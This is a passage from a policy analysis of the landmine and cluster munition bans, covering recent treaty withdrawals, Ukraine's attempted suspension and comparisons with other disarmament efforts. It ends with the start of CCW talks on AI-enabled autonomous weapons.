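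**Casualty figures depend on who is counting.** In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) reported 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. Five months later, the final figure was 1,891. With the June figure, the world total would have been 5,783, an apparent 8% fall from 2024.

**Casualty counts are a poor measure of how many mines armies lay.** The same preliminary data listed 275 casualties in Ukraine, where two armies were laying mines, and 296 in Nigeria. Counts may be low near a front line because civilians often leave the area and armies seldom publish their own losses.

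**They include weapons that the treaty allows.** The landmine totals cover anti-vehicle mines and unexploded shells as well as anti-personnel mines.

Comparisons with the 1990s are even less reliable. Before the treaty, the Red Cross estimated that there were 2,000 victims a month, or 24,000 a year, while Landmine Monitor counts recorded cases. Casualties have probably fallen a great deal since then, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the decline accurately.

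### Stockpiles and cleared land

Destroyed weapons are better evidence of what the treaties did, because the treaties require members to destroy their stockpiles and members report what they destroy. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, by Landmine Monitor's count. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have finished destroying their stockpiled cluster munitions, apart from live ones that six members keep for research and training. Germany keeps the most, with 50 cluster munitions containing 3,150 submunitions. Some of the destroyed weapons were old and due for disposal anyway, but a government that has destroyed its whole stock can't use it in a later crisis.

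In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometers of mined land and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). The amount of mined land cleared or otherwise released as safe fell that year. At least 65 states and other areas are known or suspected to be contaminated. Members of the cluster munition treaty released 114 square kilometers in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, but none completed clearance that year.

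The United States also complicates this picture because for years it gave more money for mine clearance than any other country, though it belonged to neither treaty. Its freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted work in Southeast Asia, and later cuts reduced the number of clearance teams in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

### Did non-parties give up only what they no longer needed?

Campaigners have often had to answer the claim that a ban without the major powers doesn't work, which Handicap International's *Landminen im Faktencheck* lists as a myth. A more careful version of the claim is that non-parties showed restraint only where they gave up nothing by doing so, and that the treaty is credited with changes in how armies fight that it did not cause.

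The American record gives this argument considerable support. In 1995 General Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said that "we kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else". FCNL (2021) cites him to show that mines are ineffective, but if he was right, giving them up was no great sacrifice. The US export ban came five years before the treaty. The only limit on use that every president since Bush has kept is the ban on persistent mines, which are the least useful kind to an army that expects to advance over the ground it has mined.

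The restraint also weakened when demand for the weapons returned. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023, when Ukraine needed artillery ammunition, and with mines in 2024, when it needed a way to slow Russian infantry. Biden made both decisions, although he had earlier tightened the US rules on landmines.

But the argument doesn't explain why the rules kept changing. Military needs did not change much between 2020 and 2022, yet Trump removed the rule limiting landmine use to the Korean Peninsula and Biden restored it. From 2004 to 2022, Republican presidents loosened the rules and Democratic presidents tightened them. The Trump administration said in 2020 that the limits put American troops at risk, so at least some American officials did not think the weapon was useless. Obama and Biden were willing to face that objection to move closer to the treaty.

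Stigma may also have delayed the transfers to Ukraine. The United States waited more than 16 months after the invasion to promise cluster munitions, and about 33 months to promise mines. Fear of escalation and limited US stocks slowed other deliveries too, so the treaties cannot explain all of the delay. Still, officials treated both weapons as needing a public defense, unlike ordinary artillery shells.

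On this evidence, the treaties made the weapons more politically damaging for the United States, enough to affect policy when the military need was modest but not when it was urgent. There is little sign that they restrained Russia, and China has not yet had to choose between military need and political damage.

The effect on members is much easier to see. Of the 18 countries that have stopped making cluster munitions, 17 now belong to the convention, according to UN News. The exception is Argentina. Israel looked as if it might also stop without joining, until the United States placed its order.

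## Keeping members in when security worsens

The treaties have had their clearest effect on members, so withdrawals matter a great deal. No state left either treaty until March 2025. Six withdrawals then took effect in under a year, all by countries that border Russia.

### Six withdrawals

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, six months after giving notice. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined that convention, but all five countries belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty.

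The defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly called on their countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty that same month, according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania officially withdraws from Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines*. Finland's prime minister took the same position in April. Lithuania's parliament approved withdrawal in May, and the other four parliaments also voted to leave by large majorities.

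| Country | Gave notice | Left the Mine Ban Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

ABC News quotes the governments as blaming the "security situation in our region", meaning Russia's war on Ukraine. They promised to keep following the laws of war and supporting mine clearance. The CCW's looser mine protocol still applies to them.

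Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. Lithuania's defense ministry has also considered buying them, but members of the treaty may not sell mines to anyone. Lithuania would therefore have to buy from suppliers in countries outside the treaty, which now include its neighbors.

### The withdrawal clauses

Article 20 of each treaty sets out the same withdrawal procedure. A government that wants to leave must notify every other member, the UN Secretary-General and the UN Security Council, and must fully explain its reasons. The six-month notice period then begins.

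The bar on leaving in wartime applies if the country is at war when the six-month notice period ends. If Russia had attacked Lithuania in October 2025, Lithuania would have had to keep its promise not to use mines for the rest of the war, even though it had given notice in June. So a government that fears an attack has to leave while still at peace.

The clause may therefore have led these five governments to leave sooner. They could see that Ukraine was still a member when Russia invaded and could not leave afterwards. Even a government that did not expect war soon could conclude that waiting was riskier than leaving.

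The six months also give other members and campaigners time to change a government's mind. In December 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines urged all five to reverse course, but none did (ICBL, 2025).

### Ukraine's declared suspension

In a letter of 18 July 2025, Ukraine told the UN Secretary-General that it had decided, as of 17 July, "to suspend the operation" of the Ottawa Convention, a step the treaty does not provide for. Oleksandr Merezhko, who chairs the Ukrainian parliament's foreign policy committee, had argued that suspension would strengthen the country's defenses, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Specialized committee proposes Rada suspend Ottawa Convention for Ukraine*. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to the Global Rift blog post *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*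 (2026).

The treaty has no clause on suspension, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Ukraine invoked, lets states suspend treaties on certain grounds. One is a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. War is unlikely to qualify, because the treaty's negotiators wrote a rule about leaving in wartime. Ukraine also can't argue that Russia broke the treaty first, because Russia never joined it.

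Three provisions of the Mine Ban Treaty also rule out suspension, according to ICBL:

- members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances";
- a withdrawal cannot take effect during an armed conflict, and a suspension would get around that rule at once;
- the treaty forbids reservations, and a suspension could amount to one.

The campaign also points out that in 1997 negotiators rejected, by an overwhelming majority, a proposal to let a member use mines temporarily, for national security reasons, against a non-party or an armed group. Ukraine's war with Russia closely fits the situation the proposal described.

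Ukraine's legal case is weak, but it does face a real military problem. It promised not to use antipersonnel mines, while Russia made no such promise and has used them on a large scale. Other members had to defend the treaty without appearing to side against a country under invasion.

### How the other members answered

Austria, Belgium and Switzerland formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty on 17 October 2025. Norway followed three days later and Colombia in early December. Ireland raised its objection directly with Ukraine. Several of these governments were helping Ukraine in other ways. The United Kingdom, one of Ukraine's main military suppliers, told members that Ukraine faced "impossible choices" but that the treaty did not allow suspension.

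Members met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December, but Ukraine did not attend. Campaigners worried that members would say only that the treaty "did not foresee" suspension, which would have left the question open for the next state that wanted to suspend the treaty. The text that members adopted, in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), instead affirms that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". It also calls on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage with the other members, and invites it to a "cooperative dialogue".

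Members were gentler about the five withdrawals, which were legal. The report notes them "with regret", calls them a setback and acknowledges that the five states were exercising their sovereignty. All five were still members that week and took part in the meeting. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text did not reflect how much damage the withdrawals had done.

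The response to Ukraine protected the meaning of the treaty but did not visibly change Ukraine's conduct. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) described signs that Ukrainian forces were still using anti-personnel mines and that people in Ukraine were making them. Ukraine had not submitted its annual report or given an update on the investigation it promised in 2023 into alleged mine use in 2022. Human Rights Watch asked members to press Ukraine for answers and an immediate halt to any mine use.

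Some of these problems began before the suspension. Ukraine missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile in 2010, and Greece, which is not at war, missed its own in 2008. Greece has since sent mines to Croatia for destruction.

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions condemned any use of the weapon by anyone at their September 2026 review conference in Laos, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). Mine Ban Treaty members were due to meet in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December, with Zambia presiding. On the opening day, the vice-president of the ICRC (2026) said that any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone and under any circumstances, must be condemned. No final report appears to be public as of 5 December, so it is unclear whether members took any further decision on Ukraine or on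 the withdrawal clause.

### States that joined or stayed

Three states joined the Mine Ban Treaty while five were leaving. The Marshall Islands became a member in September 2025 and Tonga in December, the first new members since 2017. Both are small Pacific island states with no land borders, so they gave up very little by joining.

Lebanon's decision to join the Mine Ban Convention in 2026 is better evidence. Its only neighbors, Israel and Syria, are both outside the treaty, and it joined during a conflict on its own territory. In *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Norwegian People's Aid praises Lebanon for showing that no exceptional circumstances can justify using mines, but one accession can't show that much. The ban mostly fits Lebanon's own interests, because the country has lived with other countries' mines and submunitions for decades and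 minefields would do little to protect it from Israeli air power.

Norway has stayed in both treaties, and it is the only NATO member with a land border with Russia that still belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. But its border is only about 200 kilometers long, in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, so leaving would embarrass it more than most members.

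Thailand and Cambodia have stayed too, although they have fought each other. Thailand accuses Cambodia of laying new mines along their border since July 2025, and Cambodia denies it. Because both are members, the dispute went to the treaty's compliance committee and the UN Secretary-General under Article 8. The Star's *Cambodia reiterates support for mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that Cambodia reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty in June 2026. Nobody has established who laid the mines, but each government can use the treaty to demand an explanation from the other, which Ukraine and Finland cannot do with Russia because it is not a member.

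### Did the ban fail, or does it still bind?

Critics of the treaty can argue that a ban without the great powers holds only until one of them attacks. On this view, European members complied fully for years because Europe was at peace, and the ban collapsed once members needed the weapon.

The pattern of exits fits this argument well. Every state that has left shares a border with Russia, and no member elsewhere has followed. Ukraine, the member that Russia invaded, has apparently been using mines. The large parliamentary majorities for leaving also suggest that stigma had little influence on politicians in these countries once they felt threatened.

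Defenders of the treaty can point to how the five states left. They announced their plans months ahead, put the question to their parliaments, gave notice and waited for it to take effect. If the ban had meant nothing, they could have stayed in and prepared mines secretly, with little fear of inspection. Even Ukraine looked for a legal basis for its actions. ICBL notes that the five abstained on the annual resolution supporting the treaty at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, rather than voting against it.

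Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Article 20 requires a departing state to explain its reasons, so the explanations show that governments followed the procedure but are poor evidence of how ashamed they were. Democracies with independent courts usually leave a treaty of any kind before breaking it, so Finland's careful exit may show respect for treaties in general rather than special reluctance about mines. Leaving has also carried little penalty so far, since the other members expressed regret but continued to work with the five as before.

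What happens next should separate the two explanations better.

| What to watch | If the ban fails under threat | If the rule still has force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the five handle mines in peacetime | They lay minefields along the border as routine defenses | They keep mines in storage and limit when commanders may lay them |
| What happens if the Russian threat recedes | They stay out | They rejoin, and Ukraine resumes reporting and destroys its stock |
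| Whether other members near a hostile non-party leave | Most of those that could use mines do | Most stay, even where mines would help |
| How remaining members treat allies that left | They help with planning, transport or production | They refuse, even when it complicates joint defense |

Canada leads NATO's multinational brigade in Latvia, so it may soon have to work alongside an ally that uses mines. The Mine Ban Treaty bans members from assisting with mine use, and it has no interoperability clause like the one Canada obtained in the cluster munition treaty. If Latvian forces decide to lay mines, Canadian officers will have to work out which parts of a shared defense plan they can take part in. Global Rift reports that Canada still calls the treaty "a core priority", but raises the question of what Canada will do now that its allies are planning to use mines again.

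For now, the critics better explain why states left, though the defenders better explain how they did it. The reasons for leaving matter more to a government deciding whether to rely on such a treaty. The members with the most reason to want mines were the ones that gave up the ban, and Norway is an exception that is fairly easy to explain. But the claim that the whole ban is failing is overstated, because more than 160 states remain and most would gain nothing by leaving.

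### Exit clauses and reciprocity

A bar on leaving in wartime keeps a treaty binding during war, but it penalizes members that wait. Members that expect an attack leave early, and those that stay too long may break the treaty's rule while still belonging to it. A treaty can therefore lose some members while others openly violate it, as happened in 2025.

A longer notice period would only partly help. If the notice period were two years instead of six months, the Baltic states would remain members until June 2027, and their allies would have more time to offer them other defenses. But nervous governments would probably give notice sooner, and some might never join.

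Negotiators could instead allow a limited wartime exception, with an end date, continued reporting and a duty to clear every mine afterwards. This might have kept Ukraine reporting to the other members. The objection from 1997 is still strong, though, because almost any government at war could claim the exception, and war is when the rule matters most. Making some duties outlast membership would be safer. A treaty could require a state that leaves to record where it lays mines, clear them and help the people they injure, since none of these duties depends on what its enemy does.

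The harder problem is reciprocity. In many arms treaties, each side accepts limits because the other does. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons worked partly this way. Many governments joined on the condition that the ban would no longer bind them against an enemy that used such weapons first, which in effect made it a promise not to use them first.

A similar condition might have kept the five formally in the Mine Ban Treaty. But they would have needed stockpiles, factories and trained troops in case Russia attacked, so the treaty could no longer have banned production and possession. The negotiators chose an unconditional ban because they believed that mines harmed civilians far more than they helped armies, whoever else used them. The treaty gave members that stopped believing this no reason to stay.

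Organizers of any treaty without the main military powers should therefore ask whether a member would still want to keep its promise if a hostile neighbor had made none. If so, the ban can be unconditional. If not, the members most exposed to that neighbor will need another means of defense in place before the threat becomes urgent. A general promise of military help may not be enough, since all five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty were already in NATO.

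## Judging which conditions produced success

Governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty within a year of Axworthy's speech, but 28 years later five members left because they wanted to have landmines again. These recent withdrawals show that a treaty can be adopted quickly and still fail to keep all its members. A government thinking of copying the method needs to know whether it tends to produce lasting membership as well as quick adoption.

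A treaty can succeed in three ways: states can adopt it, members can comply with it, and states outside it can change their behavior. The landmine and cluster munition bans did very well on adoption, fairly well on compliance and much less well on changing outsiders' behavior.

### The four-feature explanation

In 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic compared the two treaties with the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They credited all three successes to a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear deadlines and wide participation by states, campaigners, international organizations and survivors. By their count, each set of talks took seven to 15 months from launch to adoption.

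A common purpose makes negotiations easier, but organizers got it partly by requiring states to accept the goal before negotiating. This requirement helps explain both why the treaties were adopted quickly and why the largest military powers have not joined them.

The best evidence for voting comes from the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which did not require consensus and approved it the next month by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to Erickson's *Changing History?* The nuclear ban would also have failed under consensus, because the Netherlands voted against it.

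Voting isn't always necessary, though. Rutherford describes consensus as the usual way to negotiate arms treaties, and the major powers usually support the results. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one example. A vote matters when a state is determined to object.

The case for deadlines is weaker. Organizers can set a short deadline when most participants already agree, so speed may result from agreement as much as it causes it. Human Rights Watch itself notes that the nuclear talks could finish quickly because the delegations mostly shared an aim. States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty even though it took about seven years from the start of serious UN work.

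Inclusiveness gave the talks legitimacy. In the landmine and cluster munition talks, it also brought in the African and Latin American states that kept the texts strict. But full access for campaigners does not seem essential. In 2017, governments shut campaigners and the Red Cross out of the meetings that settled the wording of the nuclear weapons treaty, and still produced an absolute ban.

### The trouble with studying successes

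All three of Human Rights Watch's cases ended in a treaty. Testing whether the four features caused that result would also require studying talks that had the features but failed, and talks that lacked them but succeeded.

The landmine and cluster munition campaigns had many other things in common, any of which might have contributed to their success. Norway belonged to both core groups, rich governments paid many of the bills, and both weapons remained in farmland for years after a war. With only two cases, a researcher cannot separate the effects of these factors from those of the voting rule or the deadline.

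The success of the Oslo Process also depended on that of the Ottawa Process. Borrie and three colleagues write in UNIDIR's *Ideas for peace and security* (2009) that Oslo's organizers reused the personal networks, campaign plan and much of the treaty structure from Ottawa. This is good evidence that people can learn the method, but poor evidence that newcomers could repeat it on another subject.

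Campaigners also choose subjects they think they can win on. Erickson reports that the landmine campaign left out cluster munitions in the 1990s because it feared some governments would withdraw. Proposals that look hopeless seldom reach a diplomatic conference, so judging the method only by the conferences that took place makes it look more reliable than it is.

Rutherford found an older case in the 1899 Hague conference, called by Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, where states adopted declarations against expanding bullets, gas projectiles and explosives dropped from balloons. As in the Ottawa Process, a political leader issued the invitation, delegates decided by majority, some major powers objected, and the talks moved quickly. The prohibitions were also simple, and no inspectors checked compliance.

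This makes the Ottawa method look less new than its admirers thought. It also shows that the method may produce agreements that fail to restrain their signatories. Germany signed the Hague gas declaration, which covered only projectiles, and in 1915 its army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. Within months both sides were firing gas shells. Rutherford set out to explain how such agreements come about and left their effectiveness to others, but the Hague example suggests that adoption and effectiveness need different explanations.

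### The weapon and the period

Scholars of these treaties pay more attention to the weapon itself than campaigners do. Erickson argues that the major powers made little effort to stop the landmine ban because mines had low strategic value. Some manufacturers favored the ban because they expected to earn more from removing mines than from selling them at a few dollars each.

Cluster munitions were more useful than landmines, and resistance to banning them was stronger. Erickson thinks the exclusions in the 2008 treaty's definition of cluster munitions made the ban tolerable for countries with advanced arms industries, because they could replace what they gave up with permitted weapons. Even so, the treaty has 50 fewer members than the Mine Ban Treaty.

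Her main argument is about timing. Red Cross experts warned in 1973 that both weapons could be indiscriminate. Seven states proposed a ban on cluster munitions in 1974, but only 13 supported it two years later. The weapons hardly changed between then and the 1990s, but in her view the end of the Cold War meant small states no longer had to fit their arms policies around what the superpowers wanted.

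Other conditions also changed after the 1970s. Aid workers gathered evidence of mine injuries in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia during the 1980s, and far more campaign groups were active by the 1990s. These changes came at about the same time as the end of the Cold War, so we can't tell from the failure of the 1970s which change was decisive.

UNIDIR's contributors reply that the landmine ban was probably not a fluke of the Cold War's end, because the cluster munition ban followed a decade later. Human Rights Watch (2011) agrees and adds that campaigns on child soldiers and the International Criminal Court borrowed from the Ottawa Process. This evidence rules out an explanation confined to the early 1990s, but the bans could still have depended on a longer period of low tension among the great powers that included 2008.

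The nuclear ban is a better test of the effect of great-power rivalry, because states adopted it in 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea. Such rivalry therefore does not prevent adoption, though it may still make campaigning harder. *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?* (Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh, 2024) describes growing concern that these campaigns are losing momentum while armed conflict increases. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, is a guide to campaigning in "challenging times".

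Committed ministers helped at several points. Axworthy set a date that his allies had refused to set, and Gordon Brown overruled his defense chiefs. UNIDIR's contributors say that politicians in several other countries also overruled their ministries. But the selection problem seriously weakens this explanation, because nobody keeps a list of the committed ministers who called for a treaty and failed.

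Luck also helped. According to Human Rights Watch, 89 states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997, and most campaigners hoped only that the same 89 would sign. The Nobel committee announced the peace prize in October, and 122 states signed in December. Some of the additional 33 would probably have signed without the prize, but no later campaign could count on a Nobel Prize between adoption and signature.

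### Six cases compared

The table sets the two bans beside four other attempts to limit weapons.

| Case | Could one state block it? | Did major powers want the weapon? | Victims and object | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Very little | Almost no victims yet; narrowly defined weapon | Binding ban that includes the United States, Russia and China |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | No | Yes, but few thought it decisive | Many victims; one recognizable weapon | Binding ban, widely joined, with some effect on outsiders |
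| Small arms, 2001–2013 | Yes, until the last vote | Yes, as did every other state | Very many victims; no single object | A voluntary program, then a treaty regulating the arms trade |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | No | Yes | Many victims; a definition that took long to settle | Binding ban with fewer members and less effect on outsiders |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | No | Yes, as the core of their defense | Survivors of bombing and testing; one clear object | Binding ban with no nuclear-armed member |
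| Explosive weapons in populated areas, 2022 | No, states endorsed the text individually | Yes | Very many victims; a broad class of weapons | Political declaration that binds nobody |

### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers came about in almost the opposite way to the landmine ban. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea in 1986. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and took the medical evidence to governments, with little public campaigning. Such weapons had blinded hardly anyone, but officials could easily imagine hundreds of soldiers coming home blind.

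The United States first opposed a ban on blinding lasers and later supported a narrow one, which CCW members adopted by consensus in October 1995. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Germany and France had wanted to ban deliberate blinding by any laser, but the Americans and British got the narrower text.

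The same review conference later failed to ban landmines, in May 1996, under the same consensus rule and with most of the same delegates. The biggest difference was that armies owned millions of mines and planned to use them, while few had any plans for blinding lasers. A consensus rule is therefore a serious obstacle only when some state wants to keep the weapon.

All three great powers that rejected the landmine and cluster munition bans have joined the protocol on blinding laser weapons. But they gave up very little by joining, because no army had to change how it fought. The protocol may still have stopped a market in these weapons from developing.

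### Small arms

Visible victims are not enough by themselves to produce a ban. Guns kill far more people than landmines do, and campaigners chose small arms as their next target after 1997, but they never found a ban that governments would discuss.

Erickson and UNIDIR's contributors give similar reasons. Every army and police force needs guns, and many countries let private citizens own them. Campaigners could not argue that a rifle is indiscriminate in the way a mine is, and they disagreed about what to ask for. The arms trade is also more profitable than the mine business was. Governments had not given up on the UN's work on the subject, so there was no obviously failed forum to leave.

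The results were a voluntary UN program of action in 2001 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, which covers weapons from pistols to warships. The treaty requires members to assess the risk that exported arms will contribute to serious abuses, but each government makes its own assessment.

According to Erickson, the states leading the Arms Trade Treaty talks did not want a treaty without at least one of the top two exporters, the United States and Russia. The Ottawa and Oslo organizers had rejected that condition for their own treaties. The Arms Trade Treaty states waited until late 2009 for American support, accepted the consensus rule at American insistence, and left out transfers to armed groups. The United States signed in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a member. The concessions are still in the treaty. This outcome gives some support to those who refused in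 1997 to weaken the landmine treaty in exchange for an American signature.

### Explosive weapons in populated areas

In 2009 the idea of limiting the use of bombs and shells in towns was just beginning to attract attention. Campaign groups had collected data showing that most casualties from explosive weapons were not combatants. But UNIDIR's contributors pointed out that international law did not treat explosive weapons as a single category.

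Explosive weapons are also a very large category. A ban on using them in towns would have taken artillery, mortars and aircraft bombs out of urban fighting, and no major army would have accepted that. Ireland, which had hosted the final cluster munition talks, led consultations on a political declaration instead. More than 80 states endorsed it in Dublin in November 2022, including the United States, Britain and France, but Russia, China and Israel did not.

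Endorsing states promise to adopt policies that reduce civilian harm, including restricting or refraining from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas when this may be expected to harm civilians. They decide for themselves what this requires and don't have to give up any weapon. The organizers had a committed government, wide participation and evidence of terrible harm, but they lacked a specific weapon that states could ban outright. They got an American endorsement by asking for much less than a ban.

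### The nuclear ban treaty

The organizers of the nuclear ban copied the method most closely, and they applied it to the weapon that its owners value most.

At the 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, states without nuclear weapons expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014, where survivors and experts described what the weapons do to people. According to Human Rights Watch, 127 states backed a pledge to work toward prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. The treaty's next review ended without agreement in 2015, which gave supporters of a ban a reason to leave a forum that required consensus.

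Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban went to the UN General Assembly instead of setting up independent talks. In 2016, 123 states voted to open negotiations. A core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa rallied support in their regions, and delegates finished the treaty in July 2017 after two sessions totaling about four weeks. It forbids members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and requires them to help victims and clean up contaminated land.

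The nuclear ban had all four of Human Rights Watch's features, although campaigners had less access than before. It also had a simple object and visible victims. But nuclear weapons do not have low military value, and the ban lacked the American allies that had done much of the work on landmines. NATO's defense relies partly on American nuclear weapons, and none of the alliance members in the Ottawa core group has joined the ban. Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons but stayed away from the treaty negotiations. The Netherlands took part and cast the only vote against the treaty.

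A NATO member could give up landmines and remain under American protection, but giving up nuclear deterrence would have meant rejecting part of that protection. The middle powers that launched the earlier treaties therefore could not support a nuclear ban, however much their ministers cared about the subject.

The treaty took effect in 2021. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that it has 75 members and 26 other signatories, which together make up a majority of the world's states. Membership had already reached 68 by October 2022, so growth has slowed. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

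We can learn little from members' compliance with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, because none of them had nuclear weapons when they joined. South Africa had dismantled its small arsenal decades earlier. By contrast, many members of the Mine Ban Treaty had stockpiles to destroy.

Human Rights Watch argues that the nuclear ban treaty has strengthened political and legal norms against nuclear weapons and begun to set new standards for helping victims and restoring the environment. It also sees an advantage in the nuclear-armed states' absence from the negotiations, because nobody there resisted ambitious provisions. Supporters can also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now, while the ban treaty applies the same rule to everyone.

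The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off setting up a trust fund for longer-term help. The aid would be an achievement for people living near old test sites, and it does not depend on any nuclear-armed state.

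Critics answer that the treaty does not affect the weapons themselves. When delegates adopted it, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join, arguing that it ignored the threats that made deterrence necessary. Erickson, writing soon afterwards, doubted that the earlier strategies would have similar effects on weapons that states see as central to their defense, especially when states had no permitted substitute.

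Events have so far supported the critics. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the total is expected to grow. The president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The latest Non-Proliferation Treaty review was the third in a row to end without agreement.

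No nuclear-armed state has given the nuclear ban treaty as its reason for cutting an arsenal or changing its plans. Supporters have fair replies, which explain the lack of effect but don't show that there has been one. The ban did not cause the expired limits or the failed reviews. Those belong to the approach that the nuclear-armed states prefer, and its troubles are a reason to try something else. The treaty has also had fewer than six years to change attitudes to a weapon that has shaped military planning since 1945.

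### What adoption requires, and what changes outsiders

States seem to need two conditions to adopt a binding ban. The first is that no determined opponent has a veto, either because supporters can outvote it, as with the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, or because no such opponent exists, as with blinding lasers. The second is that the object is narrow enough to prohibit outright. Small arms and explosive weapons were not, and the efforts to address them produced regulation for the former and a political declaration for the latter. A government also has to convene the talks, but the cases can't be used to test this because talks that nobody convenes leave no record.

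Several other proposed causes look helpful but not essential. States banned blinding laser weapons even though the weapons had almost no victims. They adopted the nuclear ban even though nuclear weapons have the highest military value, and they did so during a period of great-power rivalry. Deadlines and access for campaigners probably affect how fast the talks go and how strict the text is more than whether there is a treaty.

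Changing the behavior of states outside a treaty is much harder, and the weapon's military value seems to matter most. The United States accepted the laser ban and limited its use of mines for long periods, but it kept the nuclear weapons its defense depends on. Russia kept using mines, however, so low military value is not enough by itself. Outside states also need some reason to care about the stigma, such as allies who have joined or customers who may stop buying, and it helps if a permitted weapon can do the same job.

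This second conclusion is less certain than the first because it relies on a handful of cases, and because a weapon's value is hard to measure separately from a government's willingness to give it up. Still, a group of states that can outvote its opponents but cannot make the weapon less useful to them should expect a result closer to the nuclear ban than to the Mine Ban Treaty.

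## Autonomous weapons: the first attempt to repeat the model for AI

CCW members held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to keep talking until 2028. Canada started talks on landmines outside the CCW in 1996, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2006, both after much shorter waits. A weapon can be autonomous without AI, but the newest autonomous weapons use AI to recognize their targets, so a treaty on them would be the first disarmament treaty aimed largely at AI.

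### Twelve years of expert meetings

In 2016 CCW members set up a group of governmental experts, open to every member, which has met yearly since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For several years the group agreed on little beyond general principles. It listed eleven of them in 2019, the first being that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons.

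In 2023 members gave the group the more specific job of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about whether to make new law could work on the same text. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it from session to session.

Support for the draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to start negotiations based on it. A year later the number had reached 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 members, a majority. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition campaigning for a treaty, but it lists the statements it counts.

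The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked governments not to let anyone cut or weaken the text. The ICRC (2026) called the August draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and named the parts that states had to keep, beginning with the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. American and Russian delegates nevertheless got other governments to delete or weaken widely supported provisions. According to a UN transcript, in den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the result by consensus on the final day.

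The 76 endorsements therefore belong to the text as it stood before that session. Some of those governments may like the adopted version less.

### A ban on some systems and rules for the others

Norway, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots all want a two-part rule, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

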